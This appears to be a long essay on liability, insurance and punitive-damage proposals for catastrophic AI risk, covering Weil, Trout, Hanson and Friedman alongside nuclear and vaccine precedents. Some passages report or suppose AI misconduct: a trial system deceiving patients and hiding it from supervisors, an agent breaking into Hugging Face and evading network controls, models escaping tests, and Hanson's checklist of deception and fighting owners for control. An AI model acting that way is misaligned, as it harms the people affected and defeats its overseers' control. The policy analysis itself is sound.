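Che and Spier give an example about a taxi owner. The same figures, in millions of dollars, can describe a start-up that borrows $300 million to buy chips and earns $200 million with them. For simplicity, the chips keep their value. An accident would cause $1 billion of harm, twice the start-up's $500 million in chips and earnings. Taking more care would require effort worth $18 million from the founder and would cut the chance of an accident from 20% to 10%, preventing $100 million of expected harm.

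| Rule | Repayment if there is no accident | What the founder can lose | Value of care to the founder | Does the founder take care? | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender collects before victims | $300 million | $200 million | $20 million | Yes | $200 million |
| Victims collect before lender | $333 million | $167 million | $16.7 million | No | $500 million |
| Lender also pays the rest of the harm | $389 million | $111 million | $11.1 million | No | $1 billion |

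In this example, rules that compensate victims better give the founder less reason to prevent the accident. The repayments in the table assume that the founder takes care. Lenders who expected carelessness would ask for more, and under full lender liability they would need the entire $500 million, leaving the founder with nothing. A careless version of the business is also worth nothing to society, because its expected harm equals its earnings. If it were any more dangerous, nobody would lend to it. Lender liability can therefore stop projects that are not worth their risk, even when it makes the remaining ones less safe.

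The rule in the first row also has a flaw, because a founder could borrow another $200 million against the company's earnings and take the cash out. Victims would then get nothing, and the founder would have no reason to take care. Che and Spier would therefore let lenders collect before victims only up to the amount the business needs, in this case $300 million. The founder would then take care, but victims would still recover only a fifth of their losses. Pitchford recommends holding lenders liable for part of the harm or requiring owners to put in a minimum amount of equity.

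These results assume that the lender cannot see how careful the borrower is. *Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability* (Boyer and Laffont, 1995) shows that full liability works well if the lender can observe both precautions and profits, because it can make care a condition of the loan. If the lender cannot observe profits, full liability leads to too little lending. In a reply to critics, Pitchford (2001) accepted that the perverse effect is weaker when creditors are wealthy and have bargaining power.

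Courts tried a version of lender liability under Superfund. In *United States v. Fleet Factors*, an appeals court said that a lender could be liable if it was involved enough in a borrower's financial management that it could influence how the borrower handled waste. The court expected this to make lenders insist on safer practices. But the rule also made close supervision legally risky, and a lender could protect itself by asking fewer questions. Congress narrowed the rule in 1996, so that the power to influence a borrower is no longer enough alone to make a lender liable.

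Even an unlikely liability can delay financing. According to *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), a nuclear-news repost of a *Financial Times* report, Japanese officials worried that their lenders might have to pay for a meltdown at reactors planned for Tennessee and Alabama. American officials had promised orally that the lenders would not have to pay, but had not put this promise in a binding legal document.

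### Corporate investors in AI companies

Che and Spier apply the same reasoning to outside shareholders. Investors who may have to pay for accidents will demand a larger share of the company, which leaves the founder with less to lose. Che and Spier think that shareholder liability helps only if investors can monitor or control the company, and that most investors cannot.

Pitchford's objection is serious for small developers but minor for the largest ones. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of an accident that leaves $1 trillion in damages unpaid. Investors would want about $1 billion in return for bearing that risk. That is the entire value of a start-up worth $1 billion, but less than 0.1% of a developer worth $1.25 trillion, whose founders would have almost as much to lose as before. For the largest developers, the important question is whether liable investors would use their influence.

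Large technology companies are better placed to monitor the safety of the AI developers they invest in than a bank is to monitor a chemical plant it lends to. Amazon, Google and Microsoft employ people who understand AI safety, and they rent computing to these developers. They could make independent testing a condition of new funding or computing. But they also compete with the developers, so the developers may not want to show them the results of internal tests.

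If liability depended on control, such investors would have a reason to give up votes and board seats, much as *Fleet Factors* gave banks a reason to stop supervising borrowers. A proportional rule avoids this because an investor would owe the same amount with or without a vote, and so would gain from using any influence it had. The rule would also have to cover investments that are not yet shares, such as Anthropic's convertible notes, because investors might otherwise delay converting them to avoid liability. Hansmann and Kraakman think courts could treat debt as shares when investors use it to avoid liability, as courts already do in tax cases.

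### Making rivals share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when one frontier developer causes a catastrophe it cannot fully pay for, the others should pay the rest. The idea comes from state guaranty associations, through which American insurers cover the claims of a failed insurer. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula might estimate from its computing, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

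If rivals had to cover what a developer could not pay, victims would clearly recover more, but the effect on how careful developers are is less obvious. Suppose, with invented figures, that five developers each have $100 billion and a 1% chance a year of causing $500 billion of harm. If one causes an accident, it loses its $100 billion and the other four pay $100 billion each.

Suppose a safety programme costing $1.2 billion a year would halve one developer's risk, preventing $2.5 billion of expected harm a year. The developer would save only $500 million. It would save the same amount without shared liability, because it loses everything it has in either case. Its rivals would save the other $2 billion, because they would be less likely to have to pay for harm the developer causes.

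Risk-based contributions could give the developer a reason to buy the programme. If the formula rated a developer with the programme as half as risky, its contribution after a rival's accident would fall from $100 billion to about $57 billion. This would save it an average of about $1.7 billion a year, and that saving plus the $500 million is more than the programme costs. But a formula based on computing, model size and revenue would discourage growth without rewarding care, because these measure a developer's size and the programme changes none of them. To reward care, an assessor would need to judge each developer's precautions, which insurers have found difficult.

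Rivals could also put pressure on the careless developer. In the example, each would gain $500 million a year from the programme. None would pay the missing $700 million alone, but two could share it and both come out ahead. Each would prefer to let the others pay, but such free-riding is easier to overcome among five companies than among thousands of potential victims, which is an advantage of Friedman's scheme.

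But rivals need information about a developer to put pressure on it. They can test its released models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 when they ran safety tests on each other's models. Rivals could not have seen the warnings inside OpenAI before the break-in at Hugging Face. Friedman expects developers to agree on safety practices and outside audits, or to form a mutual insurer that charges riskier members more.

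Antitrust law complicates such agreements. Friedman thinks courts would allow genuine cooperation on safety but favors an explicit exemption to remove doubt. An agreement to delay dangerous releases might do the most good, since developers are racing one another, but it also looks the most like a cartel. Companies that cooperate on safety could also set standards that keep out new competitors. An exemption for sharing incident reports and audit results would carry less risk than one for agreements about when to release models or what to charge. A regulator could review any agreement that went beyond sharing this information.

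Moral hazard also depends on when rivals start paying. In Friedman's simplest version, they pay only once the responsible developer has nothing left. Friedman also considers having them pay earlier, so that a company that might be close to a safety breakthrough can avoid bankruptcy. If rivals started paying after the first $50 billion, the developer in the example would save only $250 million a year from the programme instead of $500 million. Friedman suggests treating the early payments as loans that the developer must repay, which would restore some of its incentive to run the programme.

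Shared liability also has limits. A careful company with little cash could go bankrupt because of a rival's mistake, especially if the accident also drove away its customers. Foreign developers might never pay, and American ones could move abroad. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, far more than the leading developers' combined equity.

### How the nuclear industry pays

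American nuclear power companies already share liability for accidents under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress has extended to 2065. Reactor owners must assume all liability to the public, so victims do not have to work out whether an operator or a supplier was at fault. After a severe release of radiation, owners also give up most of their legal defences. The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

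| Layer | Who pays | Amount per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurer of the plant where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Payments after the accident | Owners of all 95 large reactors, equally | Up to $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5% more, or about $750 million |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress decides | Not fixed in advance |

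Owners pay their share of the second layer in instalments of at most $24.7 million a year per reactor. Collecting the full share could therefore take more than six years, which protects the owners but may delay payments to victims.

Nobody has yet needed the second layer. Three Mile Island cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. For the larger 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, the Congressional Research Service cites media reports of more than $90 billion in damages to the public. Liability for a similar American accident involving three reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion.

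The second layer by itself gives an owner little reason to be careful. The owner of a single reactor would pay at most $166 million, or 1% of the $16.3 billion that victims could receive, whether the accident happened at its own reactor or at another in the country. Under Friedman's scheme, by contrast, a developer would lose everything it had before its rivals paid. A reactor owner does have other reasons to be careful, including federal regulation, insurers' inspections and the risk of losing its reactor.

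The arrangement gives owners a much stronger reason to watch one another, because nearly all of the second layer comes from companies that did not cause the accident. When one company's managers ignored warnings from the industry's own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the institute shared them with the company's board and the federal regulator, which led two top executives to leave. This oversight can't be credited mainly to shared liability, because the owners who set up the institute also feared losing public support and facing stricter rules.

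### What Trout would copy for AI

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout proposes a similar system for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The law might define them by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, or whether they involve biological weapons or critical infrastructure. Frontier developers would be strictly liable for them, and nobody else would be liable. Each developer would have to buy insurance, either from a pool of insurers or from a mutual insurer linked to an inspection body like the nuclear industry's.

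Trout would also cap the developer's liability to keep premiums affordable. As in the nuclear system, the cap would be more than the company could be expected to pay by itself, so insurance would have to cover the rest. Trout doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful, though it would discourage some activity. Another reason Trout gives for compulsory insurance is that the developers that move fastest may be those that most underestimate the danger, and a premium makes them pay according to the insurer's estimate.

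Price-Anderson places liability on the company that runs a reactor and spares the company that designed it. Trout would reverse this for AI, placing liability on the company that built the model and sparing the business that uses it. Trout argues that developers can prevent catastrophes most cheaply and that users can do less as models become more autonomous. This argument is persuasive when a model escapes during testing, but weaker when a business gives an agent access to a power grid, because making only the developer liable would remove the business's legal reason to restrict the agent.

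Frontier AI also has far fewer companies to share the cost. The owners of 95 nuclear reactors can raise $15 billion by paying $158 million per reactor. Five AI developers would have to pay $20 billion each to raise $100 billion, and some would need the money just as the accident was destroying their business.

### The government as insurer of last resort

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes compulsory government cover for losses that no company or group of companies could pay. Developers would pay a fee for each training run above a certain size, and in return the government would take on their liability for disasters that private insurers could not cover. Size would be measured by effective compute, which is the number of calculations multiplied by an estimate of how efficient the developer's methods are.

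A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and would survey independent experts and developers every year to estimate its probability. The agency might ask them how likely a particular disaster is within a set time if someone trains a model with a given amount of computing. The fee would be the estimated harm multiplied by the estimated probability. If a disaster would cost $100 trillion and its estimated probability were one in 100,000 per training run, the fee would be $1 billion.

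Trout wants to reward honest answers with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will choose each answer. An answer scores *log(x/y)*, where *x* is the fraction of experts who choose it and *y* is their average prediction, so it scores well if it is more common than predicted. An answer that 30% choose gets a positive score if the average prediction was 20%, while one that 40% choose gets a negative score if the prediction was 50%. People tend to expect their own view to be more common than others predict, so each expert does best by reporting it truthfully if most others do too.

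Developers would still want to understate the risk to lower their fees. Trout would calculate each developer's fee without using that developer's answers, and would make sure that most of the experts had no financial interest. The government would heavily fine developers that coordinated their answers and would reward whistleblowers.

The method encourages honesty, but it cannot correct a mistake that most experts share. No one can check an estimate of a disaster that has never happened. In the example above, raising the estimated chance tenfold would raise the fee from $1 billion to $10 billion, and reasonable experts could easily disagree by that much. The fee could be too low to matter or high enough to stop most training.

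Trout argues that governments already insure large disasters in practice, because they cannot credibly promise to abandon the victims or let a vital industry collapse. A developer that expects a rescue gets this protection for free. Under Trout's scheme, developers would pay for it before any accident, and safer developers could pay less.

In the $100 billion illustration, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $1 billion without the $200 million safety programme and $500 million with it. Even the developer with $10 billion would buy the programme, because it would cut the fee by $500 million whatever the developer's assets. The developer would also release the model only if it expected to gain more than the combined cost of the fee and the programme.

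This works only if the fee falls when the developer buys the programme. Trout criticises the old federal fees for nuclear plants because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, which gave owners no reason to run it more safely. But Trout also recommends basing the AI fee on effective compute, which has the same weakness if nothing else affects the price. A careful developer and a careless one would then pay the same for training runs of the same size, and both would have less to lose from an accident because the government would have taken over part of their liability. The scheme therefore depends on individual fees, which Trout mentions. To set them, the survey would have to cover each developer's precautions as well as the size of its models.

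Trout accepts that the fee is a kind of tax, since it makes developers pay for the risk they impose on others. It is therefore open to Weil's objection to taxing AI, that nobody can say how much risk a particular decision adds. But unlike an ordinary tax, the fee gives the developer and its victims something in return, a promise to pay for the harm.

Trout would use the fees to help pay for safety research, with the government adding money to projects that several developers support. Under the formula Trout favours, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project that receives $4 million from one developer gets nothing more, while one that receives $1 million from each of four developers gets another $12 million, for a total of $16 million. This rewards research that helps the whole industry, though developers could exploit it by agreeing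 to support one another's projects. Because the fees would not be kept in a fund for victims, taxpayers would pay most of the compensation after a disaster.

The federal government already makes a similar promise to contractors that run its nuclear sites. According to the Congressional Research Service, it covers their liability up to $16.6 billion per accident. Because the contractors do not pay for the harm, the law relies on fines for safety violations and criminal penalties for employees and directors who knowingly break the rules. An AI scheme with crude fees would need similar penalties.

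Verstein, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, would make a different government pay, the state that chartered the company. American states collect fees from the companies they charter, so they compete to attract companies with favorable laws, including generous limited liability, while victims elsewhere bear the cost. If Delaware had to bear that cost, it would have a reason to demand more capital or insurance from Anthropic and OpenAI, which are incorporated there. But Delaware could not pay for a trillion-dollar disaster, so victims would still depend on the federal government.

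The federal government could borrow enough to compensate the victims of many disasters that would bankrupt every developer, but not if most people were dead. Trout acknowledges that governments are judgment-proof against existential risks. For those risks, the government's promise to pay would be worthless, and only the fee it charged developers beforehand could change what they do.

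## Punitive damages for near misses

No lawsuit could make a developer pay for human extinction. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 podcast interview, Weil groups extinction with disasters that would destroy the legal system or cost far more than a developer and its insurers could pay. A disaster that killed a million people would cost that much, because at about $10 million a life, the figure American regulators use, the damages would come to $10 trillion.

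Raising the damages for a disaster would not make a developer more careful if the disaster would already bankrupt it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes charging for the risk earlier, when a related accident happens that the developer can pay for. The court would award compensation as usual, then add punitive damages for the much larger disaster that the developer had risked. Courts normally use punitive damages to punish outrageous behaviour, but Weil would use them to make the damages a developer can expect to pay match all the harm it can expect to cause.

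Weil's main example is an AI system that a company uses to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. Few people volunteer, so the system deceives and pressures patients into taking part and hides this from its human supervisors. A hundred patients suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. When the company deployed the system, it could not have counted on the faults coming to light in a drug trial. If a jury finds that deployment carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm was $2 billion. Weil would then make the company pay each patient $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

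### Weil's formula

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* sets out how a jury would divide the charge among victims. In slightly simplified notation, the punitive damages for one victim are

*S = N × (c/C) × (e/E)*

*N* is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, *c* is the victim's own compensation, and *C* is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. In the last fraction, *e* measures how much the precautions against this victim's kind of injury also reduce the risk of disaster. If measures that halve the risk of the injury also halve the risk of disaster, *e* is 1. If they reduce the risk of disaster by only 10%, *e* is 0.2. *E* is the average of *e* over every kind of compensable harm the system might cause. Victims therefore receive more when preventing their injuries would also have done more to prevent the disaster.

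The jury would have to estimate *N* as a reasonable person would have at the time of training or release, using what the developer knew or should have known. Weil suggests that outside organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, could estimate it one route to disaster at a time. As an invented example, suppose tests show a 20% chance that a model can seize control of critical infrastructure and a 0.05% chance that it would if it could. The risk from that route is then 1 in 10,000. Adding up the routes gives a minimum for *N*, since the testers will not have thought of all of them.

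### A $100 billion award for a $100 million accident

Suppose a release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm valued at $10 trillion, so that *N* is $1 billion. It also carries a 1 in 100 chance of a related accident that does $100 million of harm, and it can cause no other compensable harm. *C* is then $1 million, and *e* equals *E*. The formula gives punitive damages of $100 billion. Full deterrence requires an award that large because the developer has only a 1% chance of having to pay it, which makes the expected payment $1 billion, equal to *N*.

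Weil suggests estimating *C* from the harm the system has done, since the developer will probably withdraw it after the accident. But *C* would then be $100 million and the award only $1 billion, so the developer would expect to pay $10 million for a risk worth $1 billion. The clinical trial example has the same problem, because punitive damages of $2 billion cover the full risk only if such an accident was certain to happen.

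The correct award is 1,000 times the compensation. Many developers own less than that, so they would again be judgment-proof. The table holds the risk of disaster fixed and varies only the chance of the small accident. It compares a developer with $10 billion to one with $240 billion, which is roughly Anthropic's cash after its stock market listing.

| Chance of the small accident | Punitive damages needed | Expected payment with $10 billion | Expected payment with $240 billion |
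|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion | $100 million | $1 billion |
| 0.1% | $1 trillion | $10 million | $240 million |

The rarer near misses are, the larger each award must be, and past a certain point the developer cannot pay it. If a disaster would cost *H* and the developer can pay *z*, the proposal deters fully only when near misses are at least *H/z* times as common as disasters. For a $10 trillion disaster, that means 1,000 near misses per disaster for the developer with $10 billion, and about 42 for the one with $240 billion. At $10 million per life, the extinction of eight billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, so full deterrence would require more than 300,000 near misses per extinction even for the richer developer.

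Partial deterrence is still worth having. Without punitive damages, the developer with $10 billion would expect to pay about $2 million, half for the small accident and half for the disaster. With punitive damages, it would expect to pay about $101 million, which is a tenth of the harm it can expect to cause but fifty times as much as before.

Weil would close the gap with compulsory insurance. According to Harvard College (2026), Weil was still presenting this together with punitive damages and strict liability in February 2026, and wanted the required cover to rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. In the Harvard College interview, Weil said that policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, and that the law should treat risks above that as uninsurable until a company proves it can buy more. Even with $20 billion of cover, which Trout estimates is the most a company can buy, the developer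 with $10 billion would expect to pay only about $300 million. Requiring it to insure the full award would therefore stop it from releasing the model.

Insuring these awards may also be illegal in some states. California and New York, among others, do not let companies insure against punitive damages, because a company is barely punished if its insurer pays. That reasoning makes little sense for Weil's awards, which put a price on risk, but a legislature would have to change the rule. Trout's state insurance scheme would avoid the problem by collecting the $1 billion as a fee before training, which even the smaller developer could pay.

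### Hanson's checklist

The economist Robin Hanson made an earlier proposal of this kind in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that its owners lose control of it. Hanson is less worried about this than many people, and wanted a policy that would help greatly if the danger is real and cost little if it is not. It would make developers strictly liable, require them to insure, and set damages by the formula

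*D = (M + H) × Fⁿ*

*H* is now the harm that victims suffered, *M* is a fixed sum and *F* is a number greater than 1. Legislators would choose *M* and *F*. The exponent *n* counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
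- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole other people's property

Suppose *M* is $1 million, *F* is 2 and an accident does $100 million of harm. The developer owes $101 million if none of the conditions applies, $1.6 billion if four do and about $26 billion if all eight do. Raising *F* to 3 increases the last figure to $663 billion. The fixed sum *M* makes near misses expensive even when they hurt hardly anyone. Under Weil's formula, by contrast, a victim with a trivial injury receives a correspondingly small share.

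Hanson wanted a fixed formula partly to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil answers in the interview that the formula is arbitrary, that the eight conditions do not deserve equal weight, and that many of them are matters of degree. The break-in at Hugging Face supports the last point. OpenAI's model met two conditions by acting as an agent and taking someone else's data. Lawyers could argue about three more: whether OpenAI's monitoring was negligent, whether the model's range of tasks was wide, and whether evading the network controls counted as fighting for control. With *F* at 3, the damages would be 9 times *M + H* if only the first two conditions were met and 243 times if all five were.

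The checklist also covers only runaway AI. A model that gave a terrorist good advice about pathogens might meet one or two of the conditions, however many people the resulting weapon could have killed. Weil's *N* includes that risk. But developers can predict the checklist's result more easily, and Weil accepts that a legislature could enact a formula if someone found one that tracked the risk well and was easy to apply.

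Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known believers in the runaway scenario, thought Hanson's scheme might help if governments enforced it worldwide. Another writer, in a reply on the forum LessWrong also titled *Foom Liability*, at first thought the scheme amounted to a near-total ban on advanced AI. The writer came to prefer it to a pause or ban, with the most ambitious laboratories having to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage.

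### If the warnings never come

Both proposals need small accidents that resemble the large one. Hanson argues that we should expect many of them, because the runaway scenario requires so many things to go wrong together. For each system that hides its plans and escapes its owners, there should be many that try and get caught, or that escape but lack the ability to do much damage.

That argument is strongest for moderately capable systems. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil, worried that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replied that such a system might still fail in an attempt to seize control, or might have goals so narrow that it has no reason to avoid being caught. Even if one system would give no warning, another built slightly differently might. The developer cannot know in advance which kind it has built, so it still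 has a reason to be careful.

Weil also points out that the proposal can work even if there is never a case, because developers who expect to pay for near misses might take enough care to avoid them. But developers have to believe that a near miss is reasonably likely, and an optimistic founder might not. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) concedes that the proposal does not work for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warnings.

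The break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence that warnings do come, and the harm was small enough for OpenAI to pay. But the proposal doesn't cover warnings that harm nobody, because a lawsuit needs a victim. The agent that got online without permission in May was also a warning, but nobody outside OpenAI had suffered any harm. There would also be no victim to sue if the police arrested a terrorist before the attack.

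### Removing the accidents but not the danger

A developer might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. For example, it could train its model never to deceive patients in drug trials, but not investigate why the model was willing to deceive anyone.

In theory, a developer gains nothing from this under Weil's formula except the compensation it saves. If the chance of the small accident falls from 1% to 0.1% and *N* stays the same, the award for each accident rises from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so the expected punitive damages remain $1 billion. In practice, the developer cannot pay $1 trillion. As the table shows, the developer with $240 billion would cut its expected payment by $760 million, and the one with $10 billion by $90 million, even though the disaster would be as likely as before.

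The last fraction in the formula is meant to help with this problem. Suppose a model can cause two kinds of $100 million accident, each with a 0.5% chance. In the first, an agent escapes from a test. Better containment would reduce the risk of disaster in proportion, so *e* is 1. In the second, the model gives bad medical advice. Measures to prevent that would do little to prevent a disaster, so *e* is 0.2. *E* is 0.6. With *N* at $1 billion, punitive damages would be $167 billion for the escape and $33 billion for the medical advice. The developer therefore gains most from preventing the kind of accident whose prevention also makes a disaster less likely.

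This weighting would be unnecessary if juries could measure *N* perfectly and developers could always pay, because any precaution that reduced *N* would then reduce the awards directly. The weighting matters when juries cannot tell how much a particular developer has reduced the risk, but it also requires them to estimate two more quantities.

Punitive damages might also lead developers to hide accidents. A patient who stands to win $20 million for a $100,000 injury has a strong reason to sue, and some people might take risks in the hope of a windfall. Weil proposes paying part of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety, and Hanson proposes spreading some of the money far beyond the victims. Either change would reduce the windfall. But the larger the share that goes to others, the more the developer and the victim gain by settling privately, since a private settlement would pay the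 fund nothing. A law that created such a fund would have to give it a share of settlements too.

### What a jury would have to estimate

Weil expects each side to call experts, as in other technical cases, and the jury to choose between them. The estimates would be rough, but Weil thinks this matters little as long as juries are not biased in one direction, because developers respond to the average award they expect.

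People's estimates of tiny probabilities tend to be several times too high or too low. Suppose the right award is $100 billion, but half of juries award a tenth of that and the other half award ten times as much. The average award would be $505 billion, about five times the right amount. But a developer with only $50 billion would pay either $10 billion or $50 billion, an average of $30 billion, whereas accurate juries would always make it pay the full $50 billion. Random errors therefore make poorer developers less careful and could make the very richest too cautious.

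Trout adds that such awards would give developers only a vague idea of what to fix, and that developers might prefer to spend money on lawyers rather than on fixes. When $100 billion is at stake, a legal team that lowers the chance of losing by 10 percentage points is worth $10 billion.

Weil's best reply is that every policy on AI risk depends on an estimate of how large the risk is, and that a jury can make that estimate better than a regulator because it can examine a particular system that has already failed. The jury does have better evidence, but it also has a harder task. To justify requiring a $200 million safety programme, a regulator only has to be confident that the programme prevents more than $200 million of harm. A jury has to name a specific figure, and in the illustration, raising the estimated risk of disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 adds $900 billion to the award.

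Ramakrishnan's worry that lawsuits discourage developers from investigating risks applies here too. Weil's test covers what the developer should have known as well as what it knew, so ignorance would not be a full defence. But a developer could still expect to pay less in damages if it stayed ignorant than if it described the risks frankly in an internal memo.

### Malice and recklessness

American courts generally award punitive damages only if the defendant acted with malice or recklessness. Most AI accidents would not meet that standard. The company in the clinical trial example, for instance, may have believed its system was safe. Weil wants punitive damages to be available even when nobody was careless.

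Shavell and the Stanford economist A. Mitchell Polinsky made the economic case for such a change in the 1990s, arguing that punitive damages should make up for the cases in which injurers escape liability. If a company pays for only one in four of the injuries it causes, damages should be four times the harm, even if its motives were innocent. Weil extends this reasoning to disasters for which no injurer could pay. Unlike Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier, which covers injuries that other people have suffered, Weil's covers an injury that has not happened.

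Courts have not adopted Polinsky and Shavell's rule, and Weil does not expect them to adopt the new one. Trout objects that it would require a major change across tort law. A state legislature could avoid that by limiting the change to AI, and Weil prefers legislation because developers would know the rule before the first accident. Without a new law, plaintiffs would need to show that the developer saw a serious danger and ignored it. Evidence that managers had read a high estimate of the risk and released the model anyway might be enough.

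### Constitutional limits

A new law might still not be enough, because the Constitution limits how large punitive damages can be. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003). Curtis Campbell, a Utah driver, caused a fatal crash. His insurer told him his assets were safe and refused to settle the victims' claims for the $50,000 his policy covered. After a jury awarded the victims more than three times that amount, the insurer at first refused to pay the rest, and Campbell and his wife sued it. Utah's highest court allowed $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages.

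The Supreme Court overturned the award. It declined to set a fixed limit, but said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. When the compensation is substantial, punitive damages may be limited to the same amount. In May, while challenging a punitive award against it, Monsanto (2026) told the Court that lower courts are divided over whether punitive damages may ever exceed substantial compensation.

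Either limit would remove nearly all of the deterrence in Weil's proposal. In the illustration, punitive damages limited to nine times the compensation would be $900 million. The developer has a 1% chance of paying them, so it would expect to pay $9 million for a risk worth $1 billion. If punitive damages were limited to the same amount as the compensation, it would expect to pay $1 million.

The Court also rejected reasoning close to Weil's. The Utah Supreme Court had justified the award partly by saying that the insurer would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases. An economist would consider that a good reason for a large multiplier, but the Court said that the odds of punishment had little to do with the harm the Campbells suffered.

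An older case helps Weil more. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), an oil company had tried to cheat another business out of royalties. The victim lost $19,000, and the punitive damages were $10 million, 526 times as much. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the award, and three of the nine justices reasoned that a jury may consider the harm that would have followed if the scheme had succeeded. They cited a West Virginia court's example, in which a jury could reasonably make a man pay thousands of dollars for firing a gun into a crowd even though he broke only a $10 pair of glasses.

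Weil's developer is very like the man with the gun but unlike the oil company, which acted maliciously. The company's scheme also threatened the victim with a loss of perhaps millions of dollars, so the award was not far out of proportion to the danger. *State Farm* likewise refers to actual or potential harm to the plaintiff, whereas almost all the victims of a $10 trillion disaster would be other people.

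In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), a smoker's widow had won about $800,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people who are not part of the case, though jurors may consider danger to the public when judging how blameworthy the defendant's conduct was. Lawyers seeking the punitive damages Weil proposes could argue that the award punishes the defendant for taking a risk, not for injuring strangers. But the size of the award would still depend almost entirely on what might have happened to strangers.

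Weil answers that a statute would give developers fair warning, which is one of the Court's main concerns. Hanson's formula would give especially clear warning because a developer could calculate the penalty in advance. But fair warning does not make an award proportionate to the plaintiff's harm, and with *F* at 3, Hanson's formula can multiply damages by more than 6,500.

Courts also compare punitive damages with the civil penalties for similar conduct. In *State Farm*, the most relevant penalty was a $10,000 fine. A legislature could therefore strengthen Weil's proposal by setting a large civil penalty for exposing the public to uninsurable risk. Or it could rely on the penalty alone, which developers would pay to the government. The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines, so courts might limit the penalty too, but the government would not need an injured plaintiff and could penalise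 a developer after a warning like OpenAI's in May.

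## Liability caps, exemptions and safe harbours

The Constitution limits punitive damages regardless of how much a developer can pay. Legislatures can also cap ordinary compensation, which affects a developer's decisions much as a shortage of money does. Under a cap of *k*, a strictly liable developer minimises *x + p(x) · min(k, y, h)*, where *x* is its spending on care, *p(x)* is the probability of harm, *y* is its assets and *h* is the size of the harm, so the care it takes depends on the smallest of *k*, *y* and *h*.

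In the $100 billion illustration, a developer with $240 billion and no liability cap would buy the $200 million safety programme because it reduces expected liability by $500 million. A $10 billion cap would shrink that reduction to $50 million, so the developer would decline the programme, just as a developer with only $10 billion would. It would also release the model for any gain above $100 million, although the release causes other people an average of $1 billion in harm. The programme would be worth buying only if the cap exceeded $40 billion under strict liability, or $20 billion under a negligence rule that required the programme.

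A low cap can reduce a developer's incentive to take care more than a lack of cash does. A developer with $10 billion in the bank and shares worth $50 billion buys the safety programme, because its owners would lose the whole company in an accident. Under a $10 billion cap, the company could pay the damages and carry on, so its owners would risk only $10 billion and the programme would no longer be worth its price to them.

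### What each kind of limit does

A cap sets the maximum a developer can be liable for. An exemption removes liability altogether for some kind of harm or defendant. A safe harbour removes or reduces liability only for developers that meet a condition, such as passing an audit. The table shows how each would affect the developer with $240 billion if it were otherwise strictly liable.

| Rule | Expected cost without the programme | Expected cost with the programme | Does the developer buy it? | Victims of a $100 billion accident receive |
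|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $1 billion | $700 million | Yes | $100 billion |
| Cap of $10 billion | $100 million | $250 million | No | $10 billion |
| Complete exemption | Nothing | $200 million | No | Nothing |
| Safe harbour for developers that run the programme | $1 billion | $200 million | Yes | Nothing |
| Safe harbour for developers that publish a safety plan costing $5 million | $5 million | $205 million | No | Nothing |

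A safe harbour tied to the right precaution works like a negligence rule in which a certifier, not a court, decides what care is required. It has the same weaknesses, because the developer ignores the harm that remains after it takes the precaution and gains nothing from precautions that the certifier has not thought of. Victims also go without compensation unless the law provides another source of money.

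A safe harbour is worth only what the developer would otherwise have paid in liability, so it appeals least to judgment-proof companies. If a developer with $10 billion expects to lose $100 million to lawsuits without the programme, it would not spend $200 million to qualify, even for complete protection.

Congress can also override, or preempt, state law. Because tort law is mostly state law, the effect depends on what Congress leaves in place. If it blocked all state tort claims and created no federal ones, developers would be exempt from tort liability. If it blocked only special state rules for AI developers, victims could still sue for ordinary negligence.

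### The case for limits

Vaccines provide the best precedent for limiting liability. In the 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine drove several manufacturers out of the American market. Vaccination protects people who never pay for it, so a manufacturer that must pay for every injury may stop making a vaccine even if its benefits far exceed its harms. In 1986, Congress sharply restricted lawsuits against manufacturers and set up a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, to compensate people injured by vaccines.

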